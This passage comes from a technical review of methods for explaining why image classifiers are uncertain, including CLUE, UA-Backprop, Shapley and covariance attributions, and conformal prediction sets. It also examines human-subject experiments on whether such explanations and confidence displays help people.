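CLUE looks for a similar picture about which the classifier is sure. It uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds a picture from any such code. If $r(u)$ is the picture rebuilt from code $u$, and $x_0$ is the original, CLUE minimises

$$H\big(y \mid r(u)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert r(u)-x_0\rVert_1$$

The search starts from the original picture's code and takes at most 35 steps. The explanation is the difference between the new picture and the original. For a badly written digit, CLUE might redraw the lower part. Changing the pixels directly would also lower the entropy, but the result can look like the same digit with noise added.

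To test whether CLUE removes real ambiguity, Antorán and colleagues needed data whose true uncertainty they knew. They trained a separate generative model on real data, drew artificial examples from it, and trained the classifier on those examples. The generative model gave them the correct probabilities for any altered example, so a change that only exploited a weakness in the classifier did not count as an improvement. Their score combines the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and ranges from 0 (best) to 1.

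On MNIST handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty. A single step along the entropy gradient scored 0.68 and 0.66, and a method that masks pixels and fills them in scored 0.50 and 0.38. On four small tabular datasets, the masking method won more comparisons than CLUE.

The explanation also depends on the generative model. A weak one simplifies the picture, which lowers the entropy before the search begins. The differences then show what the model failed to reproduce rather than what made the classifier uncertain.

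CLUE doesn't identify the competing classes, but the classifier can label the new picture. The main version of the search doesn't hold the prediction fixed, so for the invented bird it could end with a clearer A or a clearer B. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) describes a successor, δ-CLUE, which produces a set of alternatives within a fixed distance of the original code. If the classifier gave these alternatives different labels, the labels would be a list of competing classes.

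### Dividing the uncertainty among classes and pixels

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes UA-Backprop, a method that doesn't need a generative model. It splits an ensemble's uncertainty among the classes, passes those shares to the logits, and spreads each logit's share over the picture using a heatmap for that logit. For total uncertainty, a class's share is $-\bar p_k\log\bar p_k$. In the A/B/C photograph, the shares are 0.310, 0.368 and 0.147, so species C accounts for 18 per cent of the entropy despite having less than 5 per cent of the probability.

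UA-Backprop divides the total uncertainty into positive shares for the pixels, so it can't show that a region reduces uncertainty. A simplified version for the invented bird passes each class's share to that class's logit, then divides it among the patches in proportion to their contributions. The body gets 0.40, the head 0.28 and the tail 0.15. The body ranks first, as it does in a deliberative explanation, and the tail ranks last, although it is the only patch with a positive entropy gradient.

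UA-Backprop produces a separate map for each class, then adds the maps together in its final step. This discards the class names, which a user could otherwise have seen beside the regions.

In the main test, Wang and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked pixels and measured the largest resulting fall in epistemic uncertainty, as a share of its starting value. They left out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring is likely to increase it. The first four columns below show results for blurring up to 5 per cent of the pixels, and the last is an average that also includes the results for 2 per cent.

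| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.302 | 0.758 | 0.607 |
| Blur IG | 0.515 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.896 | 0.581 |
| FullGrad | 0.869 | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.709 | 0.574 |
| CLUE | 0.874 | 0.628 | 0.148 | 0.352 | 0.394 |

SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and FullGrad and Blur IG are ordinary heatmap methods applied to the uncertainty. CLUE does well on simple digits but poorly on photographs, which are harder for a generative model. UA-Backprop leads on average only because of MNIST. Without MNIST, Blur IG leads by 0.637 to 0.560, though the test favors it because it makes its maps by gradually blurring the picture.

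Such tests are common. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes earlier evaluations that likewise blurred, revealed or replaced the top-ranked parts and measured how the uncertainty changed. They share a weakness with other removal tests, because a blurred patch may itself be unlike the images the networks were trained on.

### Doubt that belongs to two parts at once

*Shapley values* divide credit among the parts of an input by averaging the effect of adding each part over every possible order. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) applies them to entropy instead of the prediction. We can calculate these values for the invented bird by assuming that an absent patch contributes zero to every logit, then compare them with the results of the other methods.

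| Patch | Entropy gradient | UA-Backprop, simplified | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.32 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Body | −0.05 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Tail | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The tail's Shapley value is almost zero because its effect depends on what else is visible. Adding the tail last raises the entropy by 0.145, because it conflicts with the head. Adding it first lowers the entropy by 0.123, because on its own it points to B. Averaging over the possible orders nearly cancels these effects. A map with one number per patch can't show that the doubt comes from the head and tail together.

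Watson and colleagues fill in absent features from reference data rather than with zeros. They tested the method on images by training networks to distinguish pairs of digits that people often confuse (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9). In the resulting maps, the upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 reduced epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 increased it. These results make sense, but the researchers judged the maps only by eye. Each network also had only two classes, so the runner-up was already known without the map.

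Watson and colleagues also tried the method on film reviews, where unexpected pairings such as "laughing and crying" made a network less sure whether a review was positive. In their other tests, which used tabular data, they added noise to one feature in each of four datasets, and that feature received large attributions. They also ran a simulation in which they knew which features controlled the uncertainty. With half the data missing, the method still tended to rank these features above the others, though not reliably (an AUROC of 0.682, where chance is 0.5). *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to forecasts with several time steps.

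Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, attribute doubt to pairs of parts. They measure uncertainty by the variance of an output across an ensemble, make an ordinary heatmap for each network, and compute the covariance of the heatmaps:

$$R_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}_m\big(a^{m}_i,\; a^{m}_j\big)$$

Here $a^m_i$ is the attribution of part $i$ in network $m$. Suppose the bird's head, body and tail contribute 3, 1 and 1 to A's logit in one network, and 1, 1 and −1 in another. The logits are then 5 and 1, with a variance of 4. The head and the tail each account for 1 of this variance separately, and the remaining 2 comes from their contributions varying together. The body accounts for none of it, because its contribution is the same in both networks.

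A picture can't easily show a number for every pair of pixels, so the recommended heatmap shows only each part's own variance. This can mislead. If the two networks swapped their values for the tail, both logits would be 3 and their variance would be zero, but the heatmap would still highlight the head and tail.

The simplified version nevertheless did best in tests that replaced the highest-ranked features in seven tabular datasets and tracked the uncertainty. With layer-wise relevance propagation as the underlying heatmap, its average area under the curve was 0.269 (lower is better), compared with 0.288 for applying relevance propagation directly to the variance and 0.482 for using the size of the gradient.

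Bley and colleagues also trained ensembles of five networks to label celebrity photographs as male or female, leaving out every training picture with a hat, or every one with eyeglasses. Their heatmaps traced much of the uncertainty to the hat or eyeglasses, and that share fell after further training on the omitted pictures. They examined the 100 test pictures whose uncertainty fell most, which favours a clear result. The runner-up to "female" is always "male" in this task, so it can't show whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous face or from a hat that was absent from the training pictures.

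### Finding a picture with higher competency

A hat occupies one place in the picture, but overexposure affects all of it, and a heatmap is a poor way to show that. Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, therefore generate an altered picture that the classifier could handle well. Their *competency* score is

$$\text{competency} = \max_k p_k \times P(\text{the picture is familiar})$$

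The second factor comes from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the training images. The worse it reconstructs a new image, the less familiar that image probably is. The score is calibrated on held-out images to match the classifier's accuracy.

This score can flag a picture that would pass on softmax confidence alone. If a classifier gives an unknown sign a confidence of 0.98, but the sign is only 0.5 likely to be familiar, its competency is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. A familiar but smudged sign with a confidence of 0.5 and a 0.98 likelihood of being familiar also gets 0.49, so users would need to see both factors to know whether the low score came from an unfamiliar sign or an uncertain classification.

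Pohland and Tomlin compare five ways to make the altered picture:

- *Image gradient descent* changes the pixels to raise competency while keeping the picture visually similar.
- *Feature gradient descent* also changes the pixels, but keeps the classifier's final features similar.
- *Reconstruction* simply uses the autoencoder's rebuilt version.
- *Latent gradient descent* adjusts the autoencoder's code, much as CLUE does.
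- *Latent nearest neighbour* rebuilds the held-back picture with the most similar code.

The experiments used 600 low-competency simulated pictures of the Moon's surface and 600 low-competency photographs of German speed-limit signs. In each set, 100 pictures contained something unfamiliar, such as an astronaut or a 20 km/h sign, which was not one of the seven limits in the training set. The rest had problems with brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that reached high competency. For the signs, it also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when pictures resemble real ones and was 29.79 before any alteration.

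| Method | Success, Moon | Success, signs | Distance, signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image gradient descent | 80.0 | 98.3 | 83.64 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.3 | 95.8 | 80.11 |
| Reconstruction | 88.7 | 74.7 | 8.65 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.3 | 100.0 | 8.48 |
| Latent nearest neighbour | 99.5 | 91.3 | 9.18 |

Success on this test means little by itself, because image gradient descent succeeded on 98.3 per cent of signs while making them less realistic and often leaving the real problem in place. The three methods that use the autoencoder usually corrected the visible fault, but they have an advantage because the test uses the same autoencoder to check whether their output looks familiar.

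Runner-up classes fail to explain the prediction for the 20 km/h sign because the correct answer can't appear in the ranking. A contrastive map might show which strokes favour 30 over 120, even though the sign is neither. The altered pictures, in which a digit from a known sign replaces the 2, have a similar problem because they could make the sign look like a badly printed 30.

Pohland and Tomlin then checked whether LLaMA 3.2, a language model that also accepts pictures, could identify the cause of low competency. With only the original picture, it was correct about 19 per cent of the time on both collections. Adding an altered picture raised this to 35–37 per cent for the Moon and 29–31 per cent for the signs. Most of the gain came from noise. For the 20 km/h signs, accuracy was 2 per cent without an altered picture and 0 or 1 per cent with one.

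After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples with explanations, the language model was right at least 95 per cent of the time, with or without the altered picture. The test covered six causes known in advance, and identifying those is easier than explaining a new one.

### Putting names to the uncertainty

Some recent work links the cause of the doubt more closely to the competing classes. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) produces separate maps for missing evidence, called *vacuity*, and conflicting evidence, called *dissonance*. In the usual definition, vacuity is the number of classes divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence. Three classes with no evidence have a vacuity of 1, while three classes with 5 units of evidence each have a vacuity of 3/18, or 0.17. Vacuity therefore distinguishes two cases that look the same after softmax.

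Removal tests suit dissonance better than vacuity, because blanking out a region can't add missing evidence. *Visualizing Uncertainty* predicts in one place that removing high-vacuity regions will lower uncertainty, and in another that it will raise vacuity.

Other methods identify the classes involved in the uncertainty but not the parts of the image that cause it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty among classes and builds a matrix of how much each pair contributes. On medical images graded by severity, the largest contribution came from grades 0 and 2, which are not adjacent. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), on detecting types of aircraft, separates three reasons for confusing a pair: the types look almost the same at the available resolution, the network hasn't been trained enough on the boundary between them, or one type has too few examples. More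 training data could help with the last two but not the first.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) takes the difference between the logits of the predicted class and a named alternative, and divides it among automatically discovered visual concepts. This explains how close the two classes' scores are, but the difference can't show whether the image belongs to either class.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a classifier that could help trace low confidence to specific concepts. It first estimates which concepts are present, then picks the class whose list of expected concepts is closest to those estimates. The mismatch for each concept counts as uncertainty about that class. If the estimate for "white throat" is 0.6, the mismatch is 0.4 for a Laysan Albatross, which has a white throat, and 0.6 for a Sooty Albatross, which doesn't.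 An ambiguous bird would have small total mismatches with two species, while an unfamiliar one might match no species well. The classifier would still mistake an unfamiliar bird for a known species if the two differed only in features that aren't on the list of concepts.

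## Experiments with people: recognising ambiguity, learning classes and making decisions

If an insecurity covers a part of a bird that fits two species, a person who sees only that part should be able to pick out the same two. Wang and Vasconcelos tested this in 2019 with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one region of a photograph next to example pictures of five species, including the two named by the deliberative explanation, and chose the two species the region most likely belonged to. For comparison, workers also saw random crops of the same size.

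| Outcome, per cent | Insecurities | Random crops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers chose the algorithm's pair | 51.9 | 26.3 |
| Workers agreed with one another | 59.4 | 33.7 |

Five species make ten possible pairs, so blind guessing would match the algorithm 10 per cent of the time. People shown random crops did much better than that. Perhaps the other three species looked quite unlike the bird, so that almost any patch of plumage was enough to rule them out. Wang and Vasconcelos don't say how they chose those three.

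The difference between the two rows is also smaller than it looks. If workers could match the algorithm only where they agreed with one another, they chose its pair for 87 per cent of the insecurities they agreed on and 78 per cent of the crops they agreed on. Most of the insecurities' advantage would then come from showing something recognisable, whereas a random crop can land on a branch. However, workers answered "Don't know" about 12 per cent of the time in both conditions, which counts against this reading because pictures of branches should draw more of those answers.

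The experiment did not compare insecurities with equally large regions from the ordinary heatmap, which would be a harder test because those regions also land on the bird. It also did not include insecurities made without the difficulty map, which would test whether the difficulty score helps people at all. Wang and Vasconcelos called the experiment preliminary, and their 2023 paper on GALORE reports the same figures. Like the tests against annotated parts, the experiment measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

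### Teaching people to tell two warblers apart

Goyal and colleagues had already used their patch search to teach people about birds. When a learner chose the wrong species, the software showed which parts of the photograph differed from a bird of the chosen species. The learners then took a test without any visual help. Wang and Vasconcelos describe this feedback as much more effective than telling learners only whether they were right. They also note that the boxes around the relevant parts left the rest of the picture visible, so learners could have picked up the difference from somewhere else.

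They therefore darkened everything outside the highlighted regions and told learners not to be distracted by the dark parts. They also chose a harder pair, the Hooded Warbler and the Kentucky Warbler, which vary a lot within each species and can't be told apart by colour alone. The experiment had three stages:

1. Learners tried to classify 20 pictures and could answer "Don't know".
2. They studied ten pairs of birds with *SCOUT*'s discriminant regions highlighted.
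3. They classified 20 pictures, this time with only the two species as possible answers.

Everyone answered "Don't know" throughout the first stage. In the last stage, learners who had seen *SCOUT*'s regions got 95 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent for those who had seen the whole picture and 60 per cent for those who had seen random regions. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The whole picture contains everything that the highlighted regions contain, so the 18-point difference between 77 and 95 must come from directing the learner's attention. This is probably the best evidence that discriminant maps are useful to people. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of learners, which Wang and Vasconcelos don't report. On a 20-question test, these scores are about 15 and 19 correct answers, and a few unusually quick learners could account for much of the difference.

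The experiment can't show what the confidence score contributed, because the highlighted regions came from the product of all three maps and no group saw regions made from the two class maps alone. The classifier's ranking did not affect the choice of species, since the experimenters had chosen both in advance. Learners might also have done just as well with regions that a birdwatcher had marked by hand, without finding out anything about the classifier.

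Wang and Vasconcelos suggest a more ambitious use, in which a doctor who sees the insecurities might reject the top prediction and choose a lower-ranked one. That requires people to judge when a classifier is wrong, which participants did not have to do in either experiment.

### Explaining the second answer as well as the first

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of judgement with text instead of pictures. Participants classified beer reviews or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). A program recommended an answer each time.

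In earlier studies, the program was usually much more accurate than the people it helped, so anything that made people agree with it more would raise their accuracy, even if they agreed blindly. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by choosing examples on which people and the program were about equally accurate. The program was right on 84 per cent of the reviews, and people working alone in a pilot study were right on 87 per cent of the beer reviews and 85 per cent of the book reviews. On the LSAT questions, the program scored 65 per cent and people 67 per cent.

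Some participants worked alone. The others saw the recommendation in one of four forms:

- **Confidence only:** the recommended answer and the program's confidence in it.
- **Top class explained:** the same, with the words that most supported the recommended answer highlighted.
- **Top two explained:** the same again, with the words that supported the other answer highlighted in a second colour.
- **Adaptive:** the second colour appeared only when confidence was below the program's median, about 89 per cent.

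For the reviews, LIME chose the words. One of the researchers also picked phrases by hand for a further adaptive condition, to see whether better explanations would help more. People wrote the LSAT explanations, which were short arguments for an answer, because no software could produce reasonable ones. The experiments had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition for each task. They learned after every answer whether it was correct. Those judging reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by copying the program.

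On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82 per cent accuracy. When they saw the program's recommendation and its confidence, they averaged 89 per cent, better than either they or the program managed alone. When they also saw an explanation of the top class, they averaged 88 per cent. Showing the recommendation and confidence without an explanation also raised people's accuracy in the other tasks, by a relative 2.2 per cent for books and 20.1 per cent for the LSAT.

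No form of explanation did significantly better than confidence alone on any task. Explaining two answers was not significantly different from explaining one ($p$ = 0.40, 0.42 and 0.68 for beer, books and the LSAT), and the adaptive version was not significantly different from confidence alone ($p$ = 0.31, 0.28 and 0.87). Even the hand-picked phrases made no significant difference, although on beer reviews 70 per cent of the people who saw them found the program's help useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw confidence alone.

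The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. Individual scores on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, so with 100 people per condition the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of two or three points, but not one of half a point.

Some effects also cancel out in the averages. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the top answer made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its advice more often in both cases. But on book reviews, people's accuracy rose by 5 per cent when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the program less.

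As intended, people who saw the adaptive explanations agreed less often with recommendations made at low confidence. But of the 25 reviews in each set that had two-coloured explanations, the program was right on 18 and wrong on only 7. If the second colour led people to reject an extra tenth of the correct recommendations, they would get 1.8 more reviews wrong, and they would have to correct about an extra quarter of the program's seven mistakes to make up for it. With two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but with four, people would still have to choose among the other three.

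*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern. Participants were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence in their own decisions rose. They would have done better to copy the system, which had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment adds only modest support.

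### What a confidence figure does by itself

Everyone who got help from Bansal and colleagues' program saw its confidence score, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the recommendation. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy varied whether people saw the score in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They asked 72 people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, participants could keep their own answer or use the program's. Some also saw the confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

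Participants who saw the program's confidence score used its answer more often when the score was above 80 per cent. Those who didn't see the score relied on the program about equally at every level of confidence. The score therefore helped people judge when to trust the program, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy explain this by an overlap between the cases that are hard for people and those that are hard for the program. When the program's confidence was low, people were usually unsure too, and they were less accurate than the program at every confidence level. Knowing that a recommendation was doubtful didn't help them, because they had no better answer of their own. The explanation also fits fine-grained classification well, since two gulls that a network confuses will often look alike to a person who has never studied gulls.

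A second experiment replaced the score with a bar chart that used Shapley values to show how far each fact pushed the program towards the higher or lower income. The chart didn't change how people's trust varied with the program's confidence, or improve their accuracy. It showed evidence for both answers, so a careful reader could have recognised a close case when the bars nearly cancelled, but there was no sign that participants did this. However, only nine people saw the chart, too few to rule out anything but a large effect.

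Le and colleagues explain the confidence score itself in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), using the margin between the probabilities of the two most probable classes as the score. In one example, a program predicts that a service worker earns less than $50,000, with a margin of 57.8 per cent. There are only two classes, so their probabilities are about 0.79 and 0.21. The explanation shows that if the person were a manager, the margin would fall to 30.1 per cent but the prediction would stay the same.

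The researchers gave 180 people ten questions on either income or staff turnover. Each question described three people and asked which person's prediction would have the highest confidence score. Participants who saw explanations, either as tables of examples or as graphs, did better than those who saw none and reported more trust in the program. But the explanations included confidence scores for changes to the same attributes that the questions asked about, and the group without explanations saw no scores. The experiment therefore shows that people can read and apply such an explanation, but not whether it helps more than a confidence score alone.

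When the program stored job levels as numbers, many participants wrongly assumed that confidence rose steadily with the number. Graphs reduced this error. Le and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, and an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), leaves that question to future studies. More trust is not necessarily an improvement, since Bansal and colleagues' participants also accepted wrong advice more often.

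### From reviews to birds

Unlike the bird photographs, the reviews had only two classes, positive and negative, so a word that supported one counted against the other. The second colour therefore showed the words that counted against the first answer, which the first display had hidden, much as a heatmap would if its negative values were restored. The LSAT questions had four answers, so the program had to select a runner-up. The LSAT display rescaled the confidence in the top two answers to add up to 100 per cent. For the A/B/C photograph, it would have shown 62 per cent for A and 38 per cent for B, leaving out C.

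People also bring different knowledge to the two tasks. Anyone who can read English can see why "awful" makes a review negative and notice when a highlight makes no sense, but someone who has never compared albatrosses can't judge whether a highlighted throat favours Laysan or Sooty. Highlighted regions in a picture might therefore be less useful for checking a classifier, though they might also teach the viewer something, as they did with the warblers. Highlighting also helps people read a long review faster, but it hardly saves time with a single picture of a bird.

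The danger of showing only one side seems to apply here too. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked people with no special training whether a classifier had named the right species in CUB photographs. One group of 33 saw five similar photographs of the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw one photograph from each of the five most probable species, the display that gives the method its name, *probable-class nearest neighbours*. Each person judged 30 pictures without seeing a confidence score.

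| Per cent | Predicted species only | Five probable species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99 | 79.78 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28 | 49.31 |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55 | 64.58 |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions, because the classifier usually mistakes a bird for a species it resembles. Photographs of the alternatives showed people how many similar species there were.

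The display seems to have made people both better at spotting mistakes and more suspicious. The standard signal detection measure $d'$ separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general tendency to say yes. Calculated from the average rates in the table, $d'$ rises from 0.58 to 0.82, so the display did help people distinguish right from wrong predictions, but by less than the increase in rejected mistakes suggests.

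The ten-point gain in accuracy depends on how many of the predictions are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues drew their pictures from 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions, but the classifier was right on 88.59 per cent of the whole test set. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates in ordinary use as in the experiment, those who saw only the predicted species would be right 83.2 per cent of the time and those who saw five species 76.3 per cent, both lower than if they accepted every prediction.

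On the same assumption, the five-species display raises accuracy only if more than about 29 per cent of predictions are wrong. With a well-calibrated classifier, software could therefore show the runners-up only when confidence is below about 0.71, and show the predicted species alone otherwise. This applies Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanation to birds, and their disappointing result is a reason for caution. The rates might also change on doubtful pictures, where right and wrong predictions are harder to tell apart. A user who minds missing a mistake much more than rejecting a correct answer might still want the alternatives every time. The paper itself warns that too much doubt could harm urgent decisions.

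The display showed whole photographs rather than highlighted regions, so people could compare them with the bird they were identifying but had to find the differences themselves. A *SCOUT* display for each runner-up would highlight those differences, but it might highlight the wrong ones.

### Lists that grow when the classifier is unsure

A program can also list the alternatives without giving evidence for any of them. The simplest list always has the same length, for example the three most probable classes. *Conformal prediction* adjusts the length to the picture. In its basic form, it works as follows:

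1. Take labelled pictures that the classifier didn't train on, and for each one calculate 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. Find the threshold that about 95 per cent of these values fall below.
3. For a new picture, list every class whose value is below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, a class needs a probability above 0.3 to be listed, so the list for the A/B/C photograph contains A and B. A picture whose top class has a probability of 0.96 gets a list with only that class. If new pictures resemble those in step 1, the list contains the right class about 95 per cent of the time. This is an average over all pictures, so it may not hold for the hard ones alone.

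Cresswell and colleagues compared lists of three classes with conformal lists in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). The main experiment had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three displays (no help, a list of three and a conformal list). In the picture task, people saw an everyday object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 classes. In the other tasks, they named the emotion in a comment or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, 95.0 and 94.1 per cent of the time for the objects. They hid the probabilities and the order of the classes from participants.

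People were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three on every task, with medium effect sizes. On the object task, the conformal list improved accuracy significantly over no help, but the list of three did not ($p$ = 0.1). Naming competitors for every picture therefore added little in this task, which is the closest to this report's subject. Response times showed no consistent pattern.

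Conformal lists are shorter than lists of three, averaging 1.68 classes for the objects, and people can tell from their length how sure the classifier is. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the benefit of conformal lists to both differences, but their main experiment can't separate the two effects. In a further test on the comments, making the conformal lists longer reduced people's accuracy from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent, compared with 55.4 per cent for lists of three. People did about equally well with the original and longer versions when the lists were the same length, but the longer version produced fewer lists with only one class.

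The advantage over the other displays was greatest for those lists with only one class, so much of the benefit came from cases where people saw no runner-up. This agrees with the calculation for the bird photographs, where showing alternatives did more harm than good when the classifier was usually right. On comments and names, though, the program alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

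Dongping Zhang and colleagues came closer to comparing lists with scores in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). Participants labelled 16 ImageNet pictures, choosing from all 1,000 classes. Effects such as blur, snow or frost had degraded 12 of the pictures. Each participant saw one of four displays: no predictions, the top class with its softmax probability, the top ten classes with their probabilities, or a conformal list without probabilities. Participants who saw predictions could also look at a typical picture of each suggested class.

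A list of fixed length can miss the right answer when pictures are spoiled. For the harder ones, the top ten classes included the right answer for 60 per cent of pictures in one group and 20 per cent in the other. The conformal lists included it for 90 per cent in both, but averaged 30 classes in the first group and 91 in the second. People did somewhat better with conformal lists on the spoiled pictures, especially when the lists were short. On easy pictures, the conformal lists were no better than the displays with probabilities.

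A conformal list leaves out information that a ranked list includes. It shows A and B but not that one has a probability of 0.592 and the other 0.359. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use such a list is not well defined, and that the field lacked a clear account of how these lists affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

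### Separating the score, the list and the regions

An explanation that compares the possible classes for an uncertain prediction gives people a confidence score, a list of alternatives and the evidence for each. None of the experiments described here varied all three independently.

| Experiment | Score | Competing classes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vasconcelos, warblers | Not shown | Same two for everyone | Varied |
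| Bansal and colleagues | Shown with all help | Possible answers always visible | Varied |
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | Varied | Same two for everyone | Varied, never with the score |
| Le and colleagues | Shown only in explanations | Same two for everyone | Varied along with the score |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Not shown | Varied | Varied along with the classes |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Not shown | Varied | None |
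| Dongping Zhang and colleagues | Shown with some displays | Varied | Typical picture of each class |

A direct test would show every participant the photograph and the predicted species, and vary whether they also see the confidence score, the names of the runners-up and the highlighted regions, giving eight displays. Like an entropy map, regions without names would show where the classifier is uncertain but not which species it is uncertain between. Names without regions would be an ordinary list. Comparing the full display with these two would test whether linking a region to a pair of names helps users, which is the main claim behind deliberative explanations.

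The experiment would also need a control that highlights random regions of the same size, as in the warbler study, because any highlight may make people look harder. People's accuracy should be reported separately for correct and wrong predictions. Otherwise, a display that only makes people suspicious of the classifier will look good on a set with many mistakes and bad on a set with few.

An experiment with 240 people spread over the eight displays could be enough to estimate the separate effects of the score, the names and the regions. If participants' scores varied as much as they did on the beer reviews, detecting a two-point difference would take about 120 people on each side of a comparison, and every participant counts towards all three comparisons. Testing whether the regions help only when the names are present would take several times as many people.

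Even this experiment would not show whether a confidence map helps people learn. In Wang and Vasconcelos's work, a confidence score can be a number that the user sees or the source of a map that changes which regions the software highlights. The experiments on trust concern the number. To test the map, someone could repeat the warbler lesson with three sets of equally large discriminant regions, one made without a confidence map, one with the softmax score and one with the easiness score. In GALORE's tests on annotated bird parts, the easiness score did best when the two species were similar, so learners who saw regions made with it should do best too. If all three groups learned equally well, the gain on annotated parts would be too small to matter for teaching.
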